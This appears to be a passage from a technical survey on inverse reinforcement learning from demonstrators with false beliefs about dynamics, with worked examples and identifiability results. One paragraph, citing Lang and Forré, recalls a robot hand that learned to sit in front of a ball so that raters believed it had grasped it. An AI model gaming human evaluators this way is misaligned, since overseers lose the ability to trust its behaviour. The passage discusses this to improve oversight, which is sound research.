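The steering experiment is a better test of the general problem, because the user's false belief changes how it values every position and speed. The user has to steer a point to a target in a square arena with sides of length 1. The point starts at rest in a random place, and the user has 200 steps to get it within 0.02 of the target without letting it leave the arena. Each key press changes the point's velocity by 0.01, but the user believes it changes the position by 0.01. The user also believes that any velocity the point already has carries it for one more step and then vanishes.

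If the target is 0.25 to the right of the start, a user with these beliefs who plans perfectly expects to need about 25 presses. After seven presses on the right key, the user has already covered 0.21, is moving at 0.07 per step, and begins to press left. It takes seven left presses to stop, and the user comes to rest 0.49 from the start, nearly twice as far away as the target, then begins to accelerate back.

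Reddy and colleagues limited each of the eight numbers in their model to between 0 and 1. For each axis, there is one number for each of these effects:

| Effect | Real value | User's belief | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current velocity changes position | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Current velocity persists | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A key press changes position directly | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A key press changes velocity | 1 | 0 | 0 |

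The experiment used 49 tasks with 1,000 demonstrations each, a neural network with 32 hidden units for the Q-functions, and 500 random runs to sample the constraints. The algorithm recovered all eight numbers, including the two that the user had right.

The user's failures helped reveal how it expects velocity to affect position. If the world worked as the user imagines, the point would never have any velocity, so demonstrations would contain no evidence of this belief. The real dynamics kept putting the user in states it would not have expected to reach, and its reactions to those states showed what it believed.

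Two features made the problem easier than it would be with a person. First, the model had the correct form, since eight numbers could describe the user's beliefs perfectly. Second, every true value was either 0 or 1, the limits of the permitted range, so the limits would have corrected any estimate that overshot. A person who underestimates inertia without ignoring it might have a value of 0.6, which the limits would not help to estimate.

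Reddy and colleagues state that their dynamics models for continuous tasks had at most seven parameters, though the steering model has eight. They add that larger models would need better regularisation than several tasks and the action intent prior can provide.

### Larger dynamics models

Letcher and colleagues fitted much larger dynamics models with known rewards, but they start from an agent's Q-values instead of its behaviour. Their method, *P-learning*, holds the Q-values fixed and adjusts the dynamics to reduce the Bellman error across several goals. This is the part of inverse soft Q-learning that fits T.

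One of their tests used Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. They trained an agent to move the arm's fingertip to four positions, then fitted a dynamics model to the agent's Q-values. The model was a neural network with two hidden layers of 256 units, or roughly 70,000 weights. Its normalised squared error was 0.00012. It also predicted the joints' velocities accurately, even though the training goals concerned only the fingertip's position. The researchers then planned entirely inside the fitted model and obtained near-optimal policies for goals the agent had never practised, including reaching a given velocity.

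The agent's Q-values were much less accurate, with a normalised squared error of 0.57. The Bellman equation may explain how poor values can yield good dynamics. It compares the value of an action with the values of the states that follow, so errors that are similar on both sides mostly cancel.

The number of goals needed depended on how random the environment was. In a four-room maze with 68 open squares, one goal was enough when moves were deterministic, and four were enough when wind blew half of the moves sideways. When some squares teleported the agent to a random place in another room, 20 goals were enough, although theory guarantees success in that case only with 68.

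Success with so few goals depends partly on which model the fitting procedure picks when the data don't determine the dynamics. Letcher and colleagues prove that, when the dynamics model is a table of probabilities, P-learning converges to the best-fitting model closest to its starting guess. Their Reacher network started from the guess that almost nothing changes in one step, which is sensible for an arm that moves smoothly. A person's false beliefs may be far from such a guess. An observer can check for this problem by fitting from several starting points. If the results differ but fit equally well, the data have not determined the beliefs.

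P-learning would be hard to apply to people, because a researcher can look up a program's Q-values for any state, including ones it never visits, but can't look up a person's. The experiments also provide little evidence about false beliefs, because the agents learned in the real environment and the researchers compared the fitted dynamics with the real ones. The one hint of a shared mistake came from MountainCar, where a weak engine has to rock a car out of a valley. The researchers trained one agent on positions and another on velocities, and the squared difference between the two fitted models was about 42 times smaller than their squared error against the real dynamics. Both agents may have learned the same slightly wrong model, or P-learning may have distorted both in the same way.

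Observers who care only about what the person wants can use the known tasks without fitting a dynamics model. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, train a model to predict the reward directly from behaviour, using examples of behaviour paired with known rewards. On simulated robot tasks, it inferred rewards from very poor demonstrations about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed. The demonstrator needn't be soft-optimal, and may even be signalling the goal instead of trying to achieve it. But the new behaviour has to come from the same distribution as the training examples, and the method doesn't infer what the person believes.

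## How are rewards inferred in a new task with the fitted dynamics model?

Once an observer has a model of what a person believes about the dynamics, the observer can watch that person do a task whose goal the observer doesn't know. The reward is then the only unknown in the soft Bellman equation, so the problem is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, except that the equation uses the fitted internal dynamics where most methods would use the real ones. Reddy and colleagues make this change to *maximum causal entropy IRL* (MaxCausalEnt IRL), which Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey introduced in 2010. The method assumes a soft-optimal demonstrator and looks for the reward that makes the observed actions most likely.

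### Fitting a reward step by step

Suppose the reward depends only on the state entered, so the observer has one number R(x) to find for each state x. The method goes like this:

1. Guess the rewards. Zero for every state will do as a start.
2. Solve the soft Bellman equation for that guess, which gives a predicted probability for every action in every state.
3. Score the guess by adding up log π(a|s) over all the observed actions.
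4. Change each R(x) slightly in the direction that raises the score, and return to step 2. Stop when no small change helps.

To find the direction in step 4, let N_a(s,x) be the discounted number of visits to x that the model predicts if the person takes action a in state s and follows the predicted policy from then on. Differentiating the soft Bellman equation shows that each observed action contributes

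∂ log π(a|s) / ∂R(x) = N_a(s,x) − sum over b of π(b|s) N_b(s,x).

The last term is the average over all the actions the person might have taken in that state. If the person keeps choosing actions that should lead to x more often than this average, R(x) goes up.

At the panel with crossed wires, state 1 has a fixed reward of 0 and state 2 has an unknown reward w. The observer knows that the person thinks button 1 leads to state 2, and has seen 100 presses, 73 of them on button 1. Starting from w = 0, the model predicts 50 presses on button 1 and gives a score of −69.3. The gradient is the observed number of presses on button 1 minus the predicted number, or 23. With a step size of 0.02, w rises to 0.46, then to 0.69 and 0.82, and settles at log(73/27) ≈ 0.99, where the score is −58.3. With unlimited data, w would settle at exactly 1, the person's true reward for state 2.

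The observer needs the real dynamics only after inferring the reward, to act on it. An assistant that plans with w = 1 and the real dynamics presses button 0 and takes the person to state 2. If it planned with the internal dynamics, it would press button 1 and repeat the person's mistake.

### A reward with the wrong sign

Standard IRL uses the real wiring in step 2. Button 1 then leads to state 1, so the predicted probability of pressing it is 1/(1 + eʷ), which equals 73% when w = −1. The observer infers the opposite of what the person wants. The score is again −58.3, so the observer can't detect the error from the fit.

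The fitted beliefs may also be only partly right. Suppose the observer models the person as expecting button 1 to lead to state 2, and button 0 to lead to state 1, each with probability q. Under this model, the log-ratio is (2q − 1)w. The person's actual log-ratio is 1, so the observer infers w = 1/(2q − 1).

| Probability q in the observer's model | Inferred reward for state 2 |
|---|---|
| 100% (the person's actual belief) | 1 |
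| 90% | 1.25 |
| 75% | 2 |
| 60% | 5 |
| 40% | −5 |
| 25% | −2 |
| 0% (the real wiring) | −1 |

Every row fits the button presses perfectly. The inferred reward has the right sign as long as q is above 50%, and a small error in q near 100% changes it little. The inferred reward is most distorted under models in which the person expects the buttons to make hardly any difference, because such a person would have to care enormously about state 2 to favour button 1 so clearly.

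### Why matching feature counts fails

Many versions of IRL replace steps 3 and 4 with a simpler rule. The observer counts how often the demonstrator visited each state, or encountered some other feature of interest, and adjusts the reward until the predicted policy gives the same counts on average. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) uses a loss of this kind. The loss for each candidate reward is the highest value any policy could achieve minus what the demonstrations earned, after filtering out directions in which the data contain only noise. Its gradient is essentially the predicted counts minus the observed ones.

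This rule agrees with the likelihood gradient only if the observed transitions follow the dynamics in the model. To see why, take one long demonstration with states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Let D(s,x) be the discounted number of visits to x that the model predicts from state s, and define

g(s′) = [1 if s′ is x, otherwise 0] + γD(s′,x).

With T_int for the internal dynamics, N_a(s,x) is the average of g over the next states that T_int predicts. Now replace this average with g at the state that actually followed, and weight step t by γᵗ. The contribution of step t becomes γᵗ[g(s_{t+1}) − D(s_t,x)]. When we add up the steps, each D cancels against the one from the next step, and what remains is

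observed discounted visits to x − D(s₀,x).

This is the feature-matching rule. (The likelihood in step 3 gives every action equal weight. That makes no difference at the true reward, where each step contributes zero on average.) But the replacement introduced an error at every step, whose average size is

sum over s′ of [T_int(s′|s_t,a_t) − T_real(s′|s_t,a_t)] g(s′).

If the person knows the real dynamics, this is zero. For misguided demonstrations it is not zero, and collecting more of them doesn't help.

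At the panel, D is the same for both states, so the error for state 2 is the difference between how often the person expects to enter that state and how often they do, or 73% − 27% = 46%. At w = 1 the likelihood gradient is zero, as it should be, but the feature-matching gradient is −0.46 per press. Following it lowers w until the model predicts that the person will enter state 2 on only 27% of presses, which happens at w = −1. The observer again infers the reversed reward, this time even with the correct internal dynamics.

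The fit therefore has to use action likelihoods, which is how Reddy and colleagues define it. Swapping the internal dynamics into existing feature-matching code would produce the wrong rewards without any warning.

Using action likelihoods can make the search for rewards harder. The feature-matching loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, so any low point the search reaches is the lowest. The likelihood loss is convex only when the D terms cancel. For misguided demonstrations, it is a difference between convex functions and may have false low points, so it is sensible to start the search from several guesses.

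### Ambiguous beliefs can still give the right reward

Training tasks with rewards on states determine at most the contrast matrices M_a, so many dynamics models usually remain possible, and the observer has to pick one before starting on the new task. No number of such training tasks can distinguish models with the same contrast matrices, but the choice between them doesn't affect the inferred reward if the new reward also depends only on the state entered. By the earlier invariance proof, two models with the same contrast matrices predict the same policy for every such reward. Every candidate reward therefore gets the same score in step 3 under both models, and the same rewards score best.

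In the earlier two-state example, if the person believes model A but the observer has settled on model B, the observer will still infer the right reward for entering state 2.

The wrong choice does matter for other purposes:

- *Predicting what the person expects.* The observer would think that the person expects action 0 to lead from state 1 to state 2 30% of the time, when they expect 20%. An assistant that looks up where the person thinks a press will lead, as in the earlier grid experiment, relies on exactly this kind of prediction.
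- *Rewards on particular transitions.* Suppose the new task pays 1 when action 0 takes the person from state 1 to state 2. The person values the action at 0.2, and the observer, who thinks they expect 30%, infers a payment of 0.67. The fit is perfect.
- *Tasks that end.* If no training task had an ending but entering state 2 ends the new one, the contrast matrices no longer settle the matter. For a true reward of 10, the observer would infer 9.0.

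### What behaviour leaves open about the reward

When the policy and the contrast matrices are known, the earlier log-ratio equation is linear in R. On the 49-square grid it gives 147 equations for 49 unknown rewards, so behaviour on a single task is usually enough to infer them.

Even so, in a task without an ending, rewards can be inferred at best up to an added constant, because adding the same number to every state's reward changes no choice. The constant matters only when somebody uses the reward in a task that can end. For example, rewards of 0 and 1 for the two states at the panel fit the presses exactly as well as rewards of −10 and −9, but an assistant with the second pair would end the task at the first opportunity.

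The observer can infer less about the rewards if the person underestimates what their actions influence. Adding a list of numbers z to the rewards doesn't change the person's behaviour if M_a z = 0 for every action a. If the person thinks that the red-or-green lamp from the earlier example changes colour by itself, they will never press a button to turn it green, however much they like green. The observer therefore can't learn about this preference from their behaviour.

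This gap would not matter if the person were right about the lamp, since nobody could then act on the preference. But if button 0 in fact turns the lamp red, an assistant that plans with the real dynamics needs to know whether the person minds red, and the demonstrations contain no evidence about that. An observer who corrects for a false belief can infer what the person was trying to do, but not how they feel about side effects they didn't foresee.

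A weakly held belief causes a milder version of the same problem. Suppose the true reward for state 2 is 1 and the observer has seen 1,000 presses. If the person is certain what each button does, the standard error of the inferred reward is about 0.07. If the person thinks that button 1 raises the chance of reaching state 2 by only ten percentage points, wherever they start, the standard error is about 0.63.

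### Learning rewards on the grid

Reddy and colleagues tested the two-step method on their 7 × 7 grid, using the simulated user who had mixed up the four direction buttons in the same way on every square. They first estimated the user's internal dynamics with inverse soft Q-learning. They then ran MaxCausalEnt IRL with one reward per square on ten random tasks, with ten random seeds each, once using the estimated internal dynamics and once using the real dynamics. To score a learned reward, they optimised a policy for it and measured how much true reward that policy earned.

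Standard IRL failed to learn useful rewards from the misguided demonstrations, while the two-step method succeeded. A third method, which estimated the rewards and the internal dynamics together, did better than chance but much worse than the two-step method.

The score measures whether a reward is good enough to plan with, which is easier to achieve than getting its values right. The true reward included the bonus for moving closer to the target, which one number per square can't express exactly, but any table of rewards that leads a planner quickly to the target would still score well. The test also used only the simpler of the two kinds of confusion, for which the estimated dynamics had been more accurate.

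Standard IRL goes wrong on the grid in different ways, depending on how the user has mixed up the buttons. If every press moves the user opposite to the intended direction, the user seems to flee the target, much as at the panel. If every press is off by a quarter turn, the user circles the target, and no reward on squares can explain that under the real dynamics.

The eight squares around a target in the middle of the grid show why. On each square, the user is more likely to move to the next square around the loop than back to the previous one. An observer who uses the real dynamics has to conclude that the next square always has a higher U (its reward plus its discounted future value) than the previous one. But these differences can't all be positive, because they sum to zero around the loop, where each square's U is added once and subtracted once. The fit would therefore be visibly poor,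 a warning that the observer at the panel never gets.

### How errors in the behaviour model distort rewards

Skalse and Abate proved earlier that even a tiny error in the assumed dynamics can badly distort the inferred reward, and a simple example shows the mechanism. Suppose a person thinks a certain move succeeds 84% of the time, but the real figure is 70%. If we subtract 16 from any reward when the move succeeds and add 84 when it fails, the person values this change at 0.84 × (−16) + 0.16 × 84 = 0, so it affects none of their choices. At the real odds, the change is worth 0.70 × (−16) + 0.30 × 84 = 14.

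Their theorem concerns an observer who assumes the wrong dynamics, but in the same example, even an observer who has the internal dynamics exactly right can't tell the changed reward from the original by watching the person. An assistant that planned with the changed reward and the real odds would overvalue the move by 14.

The example works only if the reward depends on whether a particular move succeeded. The grid experiment rules out such rewards by assigning one reward to each square. But Skalse and Abate point out that a restriction helps only if the restricted set contains the true reward. A table with one reward per square can't represent the reward of a person who dislikes pressing one of the buttons because it is stiff.

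Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for the discount factor γ. Suppose a person can go straight to a destination or detour through another place, and we add 90 to the reward for starting the detour and subtract 100 from the reward for completing it. These changes cancel when γ = 0.9, so the person's choices stay the same, but they lower the detour's value by 5 when γ = 0.95. Because both amounts can be scaled up without limit, even a tiny error in γ could reverse the preferred route.

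By contrast, a wrong noise scale σ is harmless in their analysis, because it multiplies all the inferred rewards by the same factor and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. In the two-step method, a wrong σ also distorts the fitted beliefs, though the two errors can cancel. In the earlier example, an observer who assumes σ = 1 mistakes somebody who is certain that button 1 works but chooses more noisily for somebody who thinks it works half the time. For both people, the log-ratio in a new task is half the reward for state 2, so the observer still infers the right reward.

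Finally, Skalse and Abate show that small errors in the observed policy can have large effects even when every assumption is correct. If the reward for state 2 is 0.01, the person at the panel wants to reach it and chooses button 1 in 50.25% of presses. If the reward is −0.01, the person wants to avoid it but still chooses button 1 in 49.75% of presses. An observer would need more than 100,000 presses to tell these rewards apart with at most a 5% chance of error either way. Skalse and Abate don't find this example very worrying by itself, because few people have goals they hardly care about, but they prove that fixing the overall size of the reward doesn't remove the problem.

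These are all worst-case results, showing that the observer's inference fails for some reward, not that it fails for a typical one. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) that combined IRL with several models of human irrationality. The wrong model could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the model improved. The table for the panel shows the same pattern as long as the person has firm beliefs and the reward depends only on the state entered.

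### Choosing environments so that rewards transfer

When a demonstrator is wrong about the dynamics, the observer has to infer the reward using the dynamics the person believes in, and an assistant then has to transfer that reward to the real dynamics. Villin and colleagues study a more ordinary kind of transfer, in which an expert understands every environment and pursues the same reward in all of them. Demonstrations are hard to collect, so they ask which environment the observer should choose for the next one.

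Their method calculates how much the expert's policy in each environment would change if each part of the reward changed slightly. If the policy wouldn't change at all, no number of demonstrations in that environment can reveal that part. The observer adds up the information collected so far and picks the environment that would add the most information where the reward estimate is weakest. The calculation requires a rough idea of the reward, so the observer first cycles through all the environments as a warm-up.

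Villin and colleagues prove that, after the warm-up, the loss from planning with the learned reward in the worst environment in the set falls roughly in proportion to one over the number of demonstrations. The rate doesn't depend on how many environments the set contains. If planning in an environment outside the set depends on parts of the reward that no environment in the set reveals, an extra loss can remain that further demonstrations within the set can't reduce.

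The tests used sets of 100 random mazes, each with 49 squares, in which an expert sought three goals of different value. Without the warm-up, the method needed 20 demonstrations to match the performance of going through the mazes in turn with 100. It often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The expert wandered at random in these mazes, and from this the observer could conclude that no reachable square was better than any other.

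The advantage of choosing environments actively depended on how much the environments differed. It disappeared in sets of ten random environments that all revealed the same parts of the reward. The researchers tested the rewards learned from the most varied sets in 1,000 new environments. The worst loss was 0.126 when they chose environments actively from the start, 0.196 when they took them in turn and 0.244 when they used only one.

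The method does not carry over directly to people with false beliefs. It fits rewards by matching feature counts, which gives the reversed reward at the panel. Villin and colleagues do allow for an imperfect expert, with an additional error proportional to how far the expert falls short of the best possible policy. That shortfall is large at the panel, where the misguided person earns 0.85 per press, counting reward and entropy together, compared with 1.31 for the best possible policy.

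The principle could still be useful if the observer calculated the information from the internal dynamics. The best environments would then be those in which the person *thinks* their actions affect the states in question. For example, to learn whether somebody minds a red lamp, the observer could add a colour switch that the person understands and see how they set it.

### When the person judges behaviour instead of acting

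People also reveal what they want by rating the behaviour of AI systems, and their false beliefs can mislead an observer there too. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. People rating videos of the hand sometimes thought it had grasped the ball when it was only in front of the ball, so their approval trained it to do the wrong thing. Lang and Forré propose interpreting each rating as a judgement of what the rater believes happened. If the observer knows that the rater believed the hand had grasped the ball, a good rating is evidence that the rater wants the ball grasped, whatever the hand actually did.

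In their model, each episode has a list of *features*, such as whether the hand grasped the ball, and the person attaches a fixed value to each feature. The true worth of an episode is the sum of its features' values. The person's rating is the sum of the values of the features they believe it has. The observer knows the ratings and the beliefs, and has to infer the values.

Suppose there are two features, "grasps the ball" and "stops in front of the ball", and the rater mistakes every stop for a grasp. We can then infer the value of a grasp from the ratings, but not the value of a stop, because the rater never believes they have seen one. Lang and Forré prove that the remaining ambiguity consists of exactly those changes to the values that alter the true worth of some episode without altering any rating. The ambiguity disappears if the true feature list of every possible episode is a weighted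 sum of feature lists that the rater would infer from possible observations. In this example, it would be enough to add a second camera angle from which the rater recognises a stop, or to know in advance that stopping in front of the ball is worth nothing.

Lang and Forré's main analysis avoids the problem of noisy choice by assuming that the rater can report an exact number for each observation. It also takes the rater's beliefs as given, although they acknowledge that nobody can specify a person's beliefs precisely. They therefore show that a substitute model is enough if it can represent every combination of true worth and ratings that the correct model allows, and if it leaves no ambiguity of its own. Model B could stand in for model A for a similar reason, since an observer doesn't need the right beliefs as long as the ones they use lead to the same values. Lang and Forré suggest building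 such a substitute from the internal representations of large AI models, but their proposal is preliminary and they leave the experiments to future work.

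## What happens when the training rewards are unknown?

The two-step method needs training tasks whose rewards the observer knows. Such tasks are easy to arrange in a game but rare in ordinary records of behaviour. The largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of fitted a model of route preferences, with 360 million parameters, to 110 million Google Maps trips. Nobody could have prescribed how much those travellers should dislike hills or traffic jams. A conference reviewer of Reddy and colleagues' paper asked how, in a real application, an observer would get a person to optimise a prescribed reward.

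Inferring the beliefs and the rewards together would be more convenient. Reddy and colleagues say their algorithm could do this in principle, but unknown rewards usually make the correct internal dynamics too hard to learn. A better optimiser would not fully solve the problem, because a change in the assumed rewards can exactly cancel a change in the assumed beliefs.

### Opposite goals, same presses

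At the panel with crossed wires, someone who wants state 2 but is wrong about which button leads to which state behaves exactly like someone who wants state 1 and knows the wiring. Watching the same person in many more tasks at the panel doesn't resolve this ambiguity if all the rewards are unknown. The observer can reverse the assumed beliefs once, swap the rewards for the two states in every task, and still predict exactly the same presses.

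The sizes of the rewards are uncertain too. Suppose the person presses button 1 at odds of e to 1 in one task and e³ to 1 in another. If the person is certain what the buttons do, state 2 is worth 1 more than state 1 in the first task and 3 more in the second. If the person thinks each button does what they intend 75% of the time, the differences are 2 and 6. The observer can tell that the second difference is three times the first, but needs to know one of them to work out the other.

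Reddy and colleagues' action intent prior restricts the beliefs to mixtures of real moves, but it doesn't rule out the reversed account. In that account, the person believes the two buttons are swapped, which the prior allows.

### Rearranging the destinations

A similar reversal works in any environment where rewards depend on the state entered. Give every state x a partner x\*, with no two states sharing a partner. Now change the beliefs so that wherever the demonstrator expected to arrive at x, they expect to arrive at x\* instead, and change the rewards in each task i to

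R′_i(x\*) = R_i(x) + γ[V_i(x) − V_i(x\*)].

In every task, arriving at x\* then has the same value that arriving at x had before. Every action therefore keeps its soft Q-value, so every V_i and every choice stays the same. The new beliefs are valid probabilities because the old ones were.

On the 49-square grid, there are about 6 × 10⁶² such rearrangements. A person who understands the grid and heads for a target on the left behaves exactly like someone who has suitably altered rewards and believes each press will send them to the mirror image of the square they actually reach. An observer would dismiss that belief as absurd, but could not rule it out from the behaviour alone.

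These rearrangements belong to a larger family. The policy in each task depends on the beliefs and rewards only through the products M_a W_i, where M_a is the contrast matrix and W_i combines the reward with the baseline action's log-probabilities. Take any invertible matrix B that turns constant vectors into constant vectors, and replace M_a with M_a B⁻¹ and W_i with BW_i. The products don't change, and the rows of the new contrast matrices still sum to zero. The rewards become

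R′_i = BR_i + γ(I − B) log π_i(a0|·).

The new account fits every task as long as some valid dynamics have the new contrast matrices. If the original beliefs contain no zero probabilities, such dynamics exist for every B close enough to the identity matrix.

With known rewards, the observer could not determine the demonstrator's beliefs about the baseline action, but this did not affect the rewards it inferred on states. The ambiguity in B, however, changes the rewards the observer infers, both in the training tasks and in any new task.

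Tasks with unknown rewards still provide some information. Adding a constant to W_i has no effect, so on the grid B has 48 × 48 = 2,304 free numbers. By this count, unlimited tasks with unknown rewards can determine 7,056 − 2,304 = 4,752 of the numbers in the contrast matrices. At the panel, for instance, an observer could tell Ann from Ben by their log-ratios without knowing what either wanted.

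Tasks with unknown rewards are also a useful supplement to tasks with known rewards. Ten tasks with known rewards determine 1,470 of the 7,056 numbers in the contrast matrices. Adding unlimited tasks with unknown rewards raises this to 5,232. The unknown-reward tasks alone would leave 2,304 numbers free, and each suitably distinct task with a known reward reduces that count by 48.

### Knowing the goal but not how much it matters

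An observer may know where somebody wants to go without knowing how badly they want to get there. Multiplying the reward and the noise scale σ by the same factor changes no choices, so not knowing the size of the reward is equivalent to not knowing σ. With σ written out, the log-ratio equation becomes

log[ π(a|s) / π(a0|s) ] = entry s of (1/σ)M_a R − γM_a log π_0.

If the person cares only about the next step (γ = 0), the second term is zero. Doubling σ then has the same effect as halving every difference that the person believes their actions make, and no set of tasks can distinguish the two.

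If γ is positive, the second term can separate them. An observer who overestimates σ must enlarge M_a to compensate, which also enlarges the second term. If log π_0 differs between states and doesn't grow in proportion to the reward, the error eventually causes a poor fit in some task.

Seeing the difference may take a lot of data. The earlier person believes model A, with γ = 0.5 and σ = 1. When entering state 2 earns a reward of 1, somebody with σ = 2 would make the same choices if they believed that action 0 leads to state 2 with chances of 0% and 20%, and action 1 with chances of about 97% and 69%. When the reward rises to 10, the first person chooses action 1 in state 2 90.3% of the time and the second 89.5%. The observer would need about 16,000 choices in state 2 to tell them apart with a 5% chance of error either way.

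### A more general impossibility

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) make a broader argument in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide an agent into a reward and a *planner*, the rule that turns any reward into a policy. The observer sees only the policy. For any reward, some planner produces that policy, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward.

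One might hope that the simplest combination would be the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann show that some absurd combinations are almost as simple as any that fit:

- The agent is perfectly rational, and its reward is for doing exactly what it does.
- The agent always does the worst thing by its own lights, and its reward is the negative of that one.
- The agent wants nothing, and its planner produces the observed policy regardless.

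Each needs only a description of the policy and a few extra lines. A realistic account of a person has to describe their biases and preferences separately, so it is likely to be more complicated.

Reddy and colleagues cite this analysis to explain why joint estimation did badly in their own experiment. But the argument allows any planner, while their joint method assumed a soft-optimal one. That assumption excludes some of the absurd combinations but not the first. If the reward can depend on the action, it could be R(s,a) = log π(a|s). V is then zero in every state, so future states don't affect the choice of action, and the soft-optimal policy is π under any dynamics. If rewards are unrestricted in this way, even behaviour on unlimited tasks with unknown rewards reveals nothing about the person's beliefs.

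Known rewards remove the premise that the reward can take any value. The planner must map each training reward to the policy observed on that task, so the observer can no longer explain the behaviour by a reward for doing exactly what the person does. But known rewards don't limit what the planner does with a new reward. A planner that matches the person on all 49 training tasks and acts arbitrarily on the next one fits the evidence perfectly. The observer can exclude it only by assuming that the person plans in the same way and with the same beliefs on every task. The two-step method therefore needs both the known rewards and the soft-optimal model.

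### Tying beliefs to what really happened

Researchers who have to manage without known rewards need another source of evidence about beliefs, and many use the record of what happened. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016) set out to estimate the reward, the demonstrator's beliefs and the real dynamics together. They look for the values that maximise

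sum over steps of [ log π(a_t|s_t) + log T_real(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t) ].

The first term depends on the reward and the beliefs, and the second depends only on the real dynamics. In this form, the observed transitions don't constrain the beliefs. Herman and colleagues assumed in their experiments that the demonstrator knew the real dynamics, so both terms provided evidence about a single model.

The joint method helps because a demonstrator's choices can reveal the effects of actions it seldom takes. In one experiment, a simulated traveller crossed a map made from a satellite image, where a move succeeded 80% of the time in the open and 30% of the time in forest. A traveller who avoids the forest leaves few records of what happens there, but the detour suggests that forest moves are unreliable. The joint method needed far fewer demonstrations than two methods that estimated the dynamics from the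 transitions alone. It also predicted the traveller's behaviour better on a second map.

The method fails when the demonstrator is misguided. In the panel example, it infers the same reversed reward as standard IRL, and more data only strengthens that conclusion.

In the grid experiment of Reddy and colleagues, the joint method that did much worse than the two-step method was a variant without this tie. It assigned a single reward to each square, which excludes the reward log π(a|s) and may explain why the variant learned anything. The two-step method also had more information, because it knew the rewards in its training tasks.

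Another reviewer of the paper by Reddy and colleagues had asked for a comparison of this sort, with a method that learns the dynamics and the reward at the same time. The reviewer thought it unfair to test only against standard IRL, which makes quite different assumptions. The published paper includes such a comparison.

The reviewer's reason for the request was that people who understand the dynamics very poorly will usually adapt their rewards to fit that understanding. The experiment doesn't address this, because a simulated user pursues whatever reward the researchers give it. A person who thinks a distant target is out of reach might settle for a nearer one. The observer would then be wrong about the "known" reward, and would explain the person's route by attributing to them a false belief they don't hold.

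### Assuming that the demonstrator is mostly right

A softer version of the tie lets the beliefs depart from the record at a cost. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, score each combination of reward and beliefs by the average, over the observed steps, of

log π(a|s) + λ log T(s′|s,a).

Here T is the demonstrator's beliefs about the dynamics, and s′ is the state that actually followed. The weight λ expresses how accurate the observer expects those beliefs to be. At λ = 0 they can be anything, and as λ grows they have to match the observed transitions more closely. Wei and colleagues compare Herman and colleagues' method to using a very small λ, but the objective in Herman and colleagues' experiments corresponds to λ = 1.

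Wei and colleagues explain that, without the second term, the fitting procedure can make the demonstrator's actions look attractive either by raising the rewards of the states they lead to or by changing the demonstrator's supposed beliefs so that the actions seem to lead to better states. It can't distinguish a truly high reward from a falsely optimistic belief. They claim only that their prior reduces this problem to some extent.

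They illustrated it on a 5 × 5 grid, using 100 demonstrations by an expert travelling from one corner to the opposite one. The fitted reward gave each square a probability of being the target, so the correct value for the far corner was 1. At λ = 0.001, the far corner received only 0.21, and the fitted beliefs included many impossible diagonal moves, mostly towards the goal. At λ = 0.5, it received 0.43, with most of the remaining probability on neighbouring squares. Raising λ to 10 barely changed the reward (0.41 for the far corner) but further reduced the impossible moves.

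The expert on this grid understood how it worked, so the prior was true. The panel shows a case where it is false. Many combinations of belief and reward explain the presses equally well, so they tie on the first term of the score. The second term is highest for the real wiring, so for any λ above zero, the best-scoring account is that the person knows the wiring and wants state 1.

The same prior does little harm when the reward is known. Suppose the observer knows that the person wants state 2 and considers only beliefs in which both buttons do what the person intends with the same probability. At λ = 0.001, the observer estimates that probability at about 96%, close to the true value of 100%, whereas the estimate is zero without the known reward.

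Wei and colleagues mainly wanted to train capable machines from limited data, and their prior works well for that. In simulations of walking and running robots, with ten expert demonstrations each, their two algorithms beat the alternatives in six of nine settings. A large λ keeps the fitted dynamics accurate where there are data, while the rest of the objective makes them pessimistic elsewhere, which discourages the robot from relying on guesses. The more exact of the two algorithms was unstable in training, alternating between near-optimal and mediocre performance. Wei and colleagues leave finding priors that suit biased demonstrators to future work.

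### Rational expectations and how to relax them

Economists usually make the strictest version of this assumption, which is rational expectations. Abbring and Daljord (2019) explain in *A Comment on "Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting"* that the observed transition probabilities then directly reveal people's beliefs.

One defence of the assumption is that each generation can learn from the previous one's experience. An and colleagues recount the economist Charles Manski's objection that this learning fails if conditions change between generations or if people can't see their predecessors' whole history. They also cite survey evidence that people misjudge how long they will live. According to one study, these errors cause the young to save 30% too little and retired people to spend their savings 15% more slowly.

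Fixing the beliefs lets researchers infer other things from the data. In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, Tsubota (2022) assumes rational expectations and infers how people discount the future, including any extra weight they give to the present. An and colleagues (2021, *Journal of Econometrics*) instead take the discount as known and infer both the beliefs and the preferences.

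Their model assumes the following:

- The next state depends on the current state and action, but not on the preference shocks.
- Beliefs are valid probabilities that don't change over time, so nobody learns.
- The reward in each period is a fixed function of the current state and action, plus a shock. The shocks are independent draws from a distribution that the observer knows.
- The observer knows the discount factor.

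They also need the partial knowledge of beliefs described earlier, and either a deadline or an extra variable that shifts the reward in a known way.

A deadline helps because the unknown reward is the same in every period. Let f(s,a) be that reward, and let V_k be the soft value with k steps left. The log-ratio with k steps left is

f(s,a) − f(s,a0) + entry s of γ(T_a − T_0)V_{k−1}.

Subtracting the same expression for k − 1 steps removes f. The change in the person's choices therefore depends only on their beliefs and on how V changes from one step to the next. The observer can relate that change in V to the choices as well, because

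V_k − V_{k−1} = γT_0(V_{k−1} − V_{k−2}) − [log π_{k,0} − log π_{k−1,0}],

where log π_{k,0} lists the baseline action's log-probabilities with k steps left. The reward has dropped out of this equation too, and with it the freedom to trade rewards against beliefs.

The method depends on choices that change as the deadline approaches, but the person at the panel has a 73% chance of pressing button 1 however many steps are left. Both sides of the equation for the change in choices are therefore zero, and the observer learns nothing about the person's beliefs.

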